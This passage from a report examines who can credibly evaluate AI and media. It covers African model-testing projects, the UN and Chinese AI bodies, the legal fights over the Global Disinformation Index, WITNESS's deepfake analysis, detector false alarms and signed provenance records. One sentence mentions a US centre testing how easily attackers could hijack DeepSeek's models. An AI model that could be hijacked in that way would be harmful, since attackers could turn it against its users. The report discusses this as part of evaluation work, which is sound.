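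The members were also a poor test of whether joint exercises can persuade sceptical governments. Kenya had chosen to join, and the United States had named it a major non-NATO ally a few months before the Network began. The multilingual exercise tested two models, one French and one American. An exercise would be much better evidence if it changed minds in a government that had refused to join, or if it tested a rival's model.

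Adan and colleagues think taking part can do harm. In their view, a country that supplies translations and a few questions may lend its name to a test whose definitions of harm, scoring rules and priorities were set elsewhere. Its staff learn to apply the leading institutes' standards but still cannot run their own test when the exercise ends, and more training on the same terms would not fix this. They also note that the AI markers did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the marking, but do not claim that one caused the other.

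Adan and colleagues compared 12 African evaluation projects to see what makes evaluators independent. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, had African designers but relied on free credits from OpenAI, whose models it tested, and several of its authors worked for the company. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial. They give their highest rating to two cheaper arrangements. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours on advanced chips, which an American foundation paid for. A South African university team had volunteers label tweets in five languages and used its own computers and some rented ones.

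This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so, as they acknowledge, projects that control their own computing are bound to score better. They also treat a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. A government that distrusts foreign donors would disagree, and could point to the American aid freeze of 2025 as a reason.

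Institutes can avoid dependence because some of the Network's tools are free. Anyone can download Singapore's testing software and the prompts from the multilingual exercise. Kenya would need to collect 1,398 answers from two downloadable models to repeat the Swahili part in full. One person could mark them in about 47 hours, at two minutes each. Kenya's institute could change the definition of harm, publish its own results and compare them with Singapore's.

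Adan and colleagues want future exercises to make this normal. Each member would lead at least one type of test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models and computing power for several years. Members could publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The arrangement would resemble the nuclear test-ban treaty's national data centres. It would also produce more public disagreements, and the leading institutes would have to accept some of them.

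None of the joint exercises tested Amharic, so a health ministry with Amharic-speaking callers would still have to write its own test questions or pay someone to write them.

### Two bodies with wider membership

The Network's ten members leave out most of the world. Two newer bodies are broader, but neither tests models.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review existing research and write a yearly summary for governments. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The selection rules call for regional balance and allow no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's first report was due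 at UN talks in Geneva in July 2026.

The panel has members from both China and the United States, so it is harder to dismiss as one side's tool than an institute inside the US Commerce Department. It could compare the American and Chinese tests of a model and explain why their results differ. But it relies on what evaluators publish, so it could do little if the US testing centre did not publish the relevant results.

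China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the organization as still settling its leadership and governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe AI among its aims. A Chinese official had said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation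 Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Those guidelines could matter to evaluators even if the organisation never runs a test. A ministry in Nairobi may follow the Network's advice on testing while one in Jakarta follows the Shanghai organisation's, and the same model could meet one standard and fail the other. A certifier could also use a lenient guideline to approve its sponsors' models. There is no evidence that the organisation intends this, and a group led by China is not automatically less careful than one led by Britain. It will be easier to judge how strict the guidelines are once an evaluator has used them to fail a Chinese model.

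Governments in the two groups could already check each other's work on a small scale. Tanzania signed the Shanghai agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and Swahili is widely spoken both there and in Kenya. Tanzanian testers could mark the Swahili answers from the multilingual exercise without seeing Kenya's marks. If the marks agreed, a government that distrusted either group would have more reason to believe the result. If they differed, the two teams could read the disputed answers together, as the three institutes did with Llama.

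## Deepfake detectors and disinformation raters accused of foreign bias

A detection service may have only a few hours before an election to decide whether a recording is genuine, while national institutes can spend months comparing how their staff marked a model's answers.

Suppose that a week before a vote, a website posts a video of the health minister admitting that officials hid deaths from a new vaccine. Whether the video is fake is a factual question, even if nobody can find the answer. But to decide whether the website is a source of disinformation, someone has to choose which errors matter, how many are too many, and whether a true but slanted story counts. Honest people with different politics will make those choices differently.

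### The Global Disinformation Index

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit also registered in the United States, rates news sites for advertisers who don't want to appear next to false stories, and supplies them with a "Dynamic Exclusion List". Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2025) lists GDI's rating criteria, which include journalistic standards, openness about ownership and funding, editorial independence and factual reporting.

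Some of these criteria are easy to check, such as whether a site names its owner. Combining them takes judgement, and a rater can change the ranking by changing the weights, without misreporting anything. Suppose site A scores 90 for openness and 40 for factual reporting, while site B scores 50 and 70. If the two criteria count equally, A ranks higher, by 65 to 60. If factual reporting counts three times as much as openness, B ranks higher, by 65 to 52.5.

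American conservatives thought GDI's ratings were partisan. GDI put the New York Post, Reason, The Federalist and The Daily Wire among the "riskiest" outlets and ProPublica among the "least risky", according to Political Bytes (2026). In 2021 GDI had also won $100,000 of American public money in a contest run by the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda.

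The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department in 2023. They argued that the department had paid for the Global Disinformation Index's infrastructure and so helped fund ratings that cost American outlets advertising revenue. The Biden administration replied that the department's Global Engagement Center had never funded or promoted tools aimed at Americans. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains that no court decided who was right. Congress cut off the centre's funding in late 2024, and the Trump administration settled the case in April 2026.

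In the Daily Wire's own report, *Daily Wire Wins Landmark Free Speech Victory In Censorship Lawsuit*, Rosiak announced that the State Department "admits role in censorship of Americans". DiResta replies that the settlement contains no such admission, and that by then the government wanted to lose. The settlement is therefore poor evidence about GDI's fairness. Until January 2036, the settlement bars the department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress, demonetise or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. It still allows tools that check the origin or authenticity of material from foreign governments and organisations, so GDI's opponents accepted something like the distinction between the two jobs.

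GDI's main defence is that it only supplies information, which subscribers can ignore. They can, but an advertiser who pays for an exclusion list presumably means to use it. The accusers' best evidence, the lopsided list, isn't conclusive, because the conservative outlets may have done worse on fair criteria. A better test of bias would be to have reviewers with different political views rate a sample of articles with the outlets' names removed.

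### American sanctions and the courts

In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded 29 categories of records from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), going back to 2018. It was investigating whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain publishers. GDI objected that the demand would expose its sources and methods, and pointed out that a federal judge had blocked a similar demand to another group, Media Matters, on free-speech grounds. The commission refused to withdraw the demand, and GDI sued.

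In a related complaint against advertising agencies, the FTC alleged that GDI had used the "misinformation" label to promote defunding disfavoured political views. The agencies settled. In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand to GDI, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026), and GDI then dropped its lawsuit.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. It relied on a law that excludes foreigners whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An under-secretary of state, Sarah Rogers, accused GDI of using taxpayers' money "to exhort censorship and blacklisting of American speech and press" (Sahara Reporters,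 2025). GDI's chairman called the ban "petty and vindictive" in Asia Times. Melford said the government was trying to censor her and interfere in the free market for advertising.

A coalition of technology researchers that includes GDI challenged the underlying visa policy in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continued, concluding that it discriminated by viewpoint (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers*, 2026). The government and the researchers then argued over how much of the policy the ruling covered, and on 4 November the judge sided with the researchers on a disputed paragraph (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*).

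In *A milestone for GDI's free speech* (2026), GDI says the July ruling establishes that the First Amendment protects work like its own. That claim is too strong because the ruling is interim. The ruling also did not address whether GDI's ratings were accurate.

Democracies can also be sceptical of foreign evaluators. The State Department gave GDI a prize in 2021 and banned its head four years later, after a change of president. Russia has used foreign-funding laws against groups it distrusts. The US government used immigration and competition law, but unlike in Russia, a judge could stop it.

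GDI describes its data as transparent but resisted handing over its methods. This is consistent, because publishing a method is different from giving a hostile agency seven years of files. But an outlet that GDI rates badly cannot show that the rating is wrong without seeing its own scores and the articles behind them.

AI evaluators sometimes test security and assess political content in the same report. When the US testing centre measured how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models, critics could dispute the method but not much about the meaning of "hijack". The centre also counted Chinese Communist Party narratives, which depended on someone's judgement of which political claims were misleading. Publishing the two sets of results separately would make it harder for a government to use a dispute about the political findings to dismiss the security findings.

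### How WITNESS checks a suspicious clip

The human rights group WITNESS started its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to analyse suspicious recordings for journalists, fact-checkers and activists who have nobody else to do it. The pilot drew on about 40 academic and commercial experts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. WITNESS has since set up a regional version in Brazil with local fact-checkers.

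A local journalist sends a clip to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, whose experts examine it with their own tools. WITNESS puts their findings into plain language, and the journalist, who knows the country, decides what to publish. Human Rights Watch also worked with the Force on a video of soldiers mutilating a body in Burkina Faso.

Some reasons for suspicion remain. WITNESS relies on donors, and some of its experts come from companies, which may want to show that their detectors work. Choosing cases also involves judgement. The pilot examined dozens of clips but investigated only six in depth, and a politician whose rival's fake was not among the six could call the selection biased.

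India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes clips from the public through a WhatsApp tip line, which an alliance of Indian fact-checking groups opened in March 2024 with support from Meta. The unit consults fact-checkers and detection laboratories. An Indian politician would find it harder to dismiss as foreign than an American group. But Meta owns WhatsApp, where many of the clips circulate, so it has an interest in how serious the problem looks.

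The Force's experts often cannot reach a firm answer. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed. The Force takes unusually difficult cases, so this figure isn't a general error rate. It is also unclear how many of the other 64% the tools got right, because often nobody can independently confirm how a clip was made.

*TRIED* (2025), by anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS, describes how deepfake detectors fail. Detectors work best on clear, nearly original files, but social media and messaging apps compress clips and can erase the traces detectors look for. Some experts declined to assess a video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine, because its quality was too poor. Loud music obscured a recording attributed to Georgia's president. Detectors failed on a radio conversation from Sudan's civil war because its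 frequencies differed from those in their training data.

Many detectors are trained mainly on English and Spanish speech, and one detector could not process the local language in another Sudanese recording. Experts who examined the data used to build popular detectors found mostly white faces, and the detectors were more likely to label videos of people who are not white as fake. Some tools compare a clip with known recordings of the speaker, which fails when few recordings exist, as with a local journalist in Venezuela.

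When tools conflict, WITNESS explains the disagreement and its possible causes. Anlen and Wojciak want detectors to show which moments in a clip look altered, rather than simply label it "real" or "fake". A useful report might show that three tools found signs of a synthetic voice between the 12th and 19th seconds, that a fourth did not, and that background music makes all four less reliable. A sceptical official could check these details, though they are harder to quote than a verdict.

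Full openness carries a risk for deepfake detectors that it did not carry in Bolivia's election dispute. Anlen and Wojciak warn that a forger who knows exactly how a detector works can design fakes to evade it, so they recommend publishing the detector's purpose and limits but not its code. An outsider could still test the detector with new clips whose origin only the outsider knows.

### Why most flagged clips can be real

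Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an election commission scans 10,000 clips, 200 of which are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. It flags 180 fakes and 490 real clips, so only about 27% of the 670 flagged clips are fake.

The table compares this with a journalist who sends in only clips that already look suspicious, half of which are fake. It also shows a less accurate detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real clips, as might happen with noisy recordings or an unfamiliar language. All the numbers are invented.

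| 10,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flagged clips that are fake | Unflagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fake, clear recordings | 180 | 490 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2% fake, poor recordings | 140 | 1,960 | 7% | 0.8% |
| Half fake, clear recordings | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 10% |
| Half fake, poor recordings | 3,500 | 1,000 | 78% | 27% |

A flagged clip is much more likely to be fake if a journalist has already screened the clips, which is a good reason to keep local journalists in the process. A second detector can also help. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 87% of the clips that both flagged in the first row would be fake. In practice, both detectors may misclassify the same bad recording, and if they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 27%.

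Uneven errors can also look like political bias. Suppose two parties each post 5,000 genuine clips, and one party's speakers use a language the detector handles badly. At the error rates above, the detector would wrongly flag 1,000 of that party's clips as fake, compared with 250 of its rival's. The party would have good grounds for complaint even if the foreign developer knew nothing about it.

The last column matters when a politician claims that a genuine recording is fake. A Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts concluded it was authentic but found this hard to demonstrate, because no single moment can prove authenticity in the way that one altered moment can prove manipulation. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* calls the benefit politicians get from such denials the "liar's dividend".

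### What citizen election observers can do

That guide, funded by Sweden's aid agency, is for citizens who observe their own country's elections. The Institute thinks they are better placed than foreigners to monitor AI-generated content because they recognise local slang and viral trends. It advises them to decide what they want to learn before choosing software, and to look for locally developed detectors, which may have been trained on more relevant material.

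The guide treats a detector's score as one clue among several. Observers should look at who first posted a clip and whether that account would plausibly have it. They can also ask a broadcaster whether it aired a report carrying its logo, or check a politician's public calendar. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. A phone call to her campaign could have settled whether she had withdrawn faster than a debate over the video's visual details.

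These checks also suit a sceptical government because its officials can repeat them without trusting a foreign laboratory. They work less well for a secret recording of a private conversation, because the only witnesses may have reasons to lie.

The Institute distinguishes observation from fact-checking. Observers should assess how synthetic content affects an election as a whole, so they might record each item's type, apparent purpose, reach and whether it carried an AI label. They should also state which platforms they watched and what they could not see, such as private WhatsApp groups. The guide warns against alarm, since the Institute had not seen AI-generated content systematically change an election's outcome. Observers will be easier to believe when they report a serious problem if they have also reported finding little synthetic content in other campaigns.

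The guide warns that authoritarian governments can use recommendations against false content to justify censorship, and it favours measures that reveal who produced or paid for a message. Such measures would also reduce the need for observers to decide which political claims are true.

### Signed records of a clip's origin

A newsroom can attach evidence of where its footage came from instead of looking for signs of forgery. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, created the best-known system for doing this.

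A camera or editing program calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, records how the file was made or changed, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links that key to its owner, such as a camera maker or broadcaster. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it accepts. If anyone has altered the file without adding a new signed record, the check fails.

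This avoids the false-alarm problem because the software doesn't rely on how the clip looks, but it works only for people who use it. The National Democratic Institute stresses that a missing record does not make a clip fake, and most recordings of a sudden event may have none. Anlen and Wojciak note that platforms often reprocess files and change their attached data, so even a signed clip may reach voters without its record.

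A valid signature also doesn't show that a clip is true. A broadcaster can sign a staged scene, and someone with a signing camera can film a deepfake playing on a screen. The signature mainly identifies who vouches for the file, which helps viewers if they trust that person or company.

The coalition keeps a list that software can use to decide which authorities' certificates to accept, but a government that distrusts large Western technology companies may not want them deciding whose footage appears as verified. Foreign software might not recognise valid signatures from the country's own broadcaster. The government could set up a national authority and require local software to accept it, but a dishonest authority could issue a certificate in an opposition newspaper's name to somebody else. A public log of every certificate would at least let the newspaper discover the impostor, as similar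 logs already do for websites.

Signed records can also endanger the people who make them. Even if a record doesn't name the person filming, the police might be able to identify them from the time, place and type of camera. Anlen and Wojciak want detection results to leave out who created or shared a clip, to protect privacy. Someone who films soldiers attacking civilians may have to send the video without a record, and a newsroom would then have to check it by the older methods.
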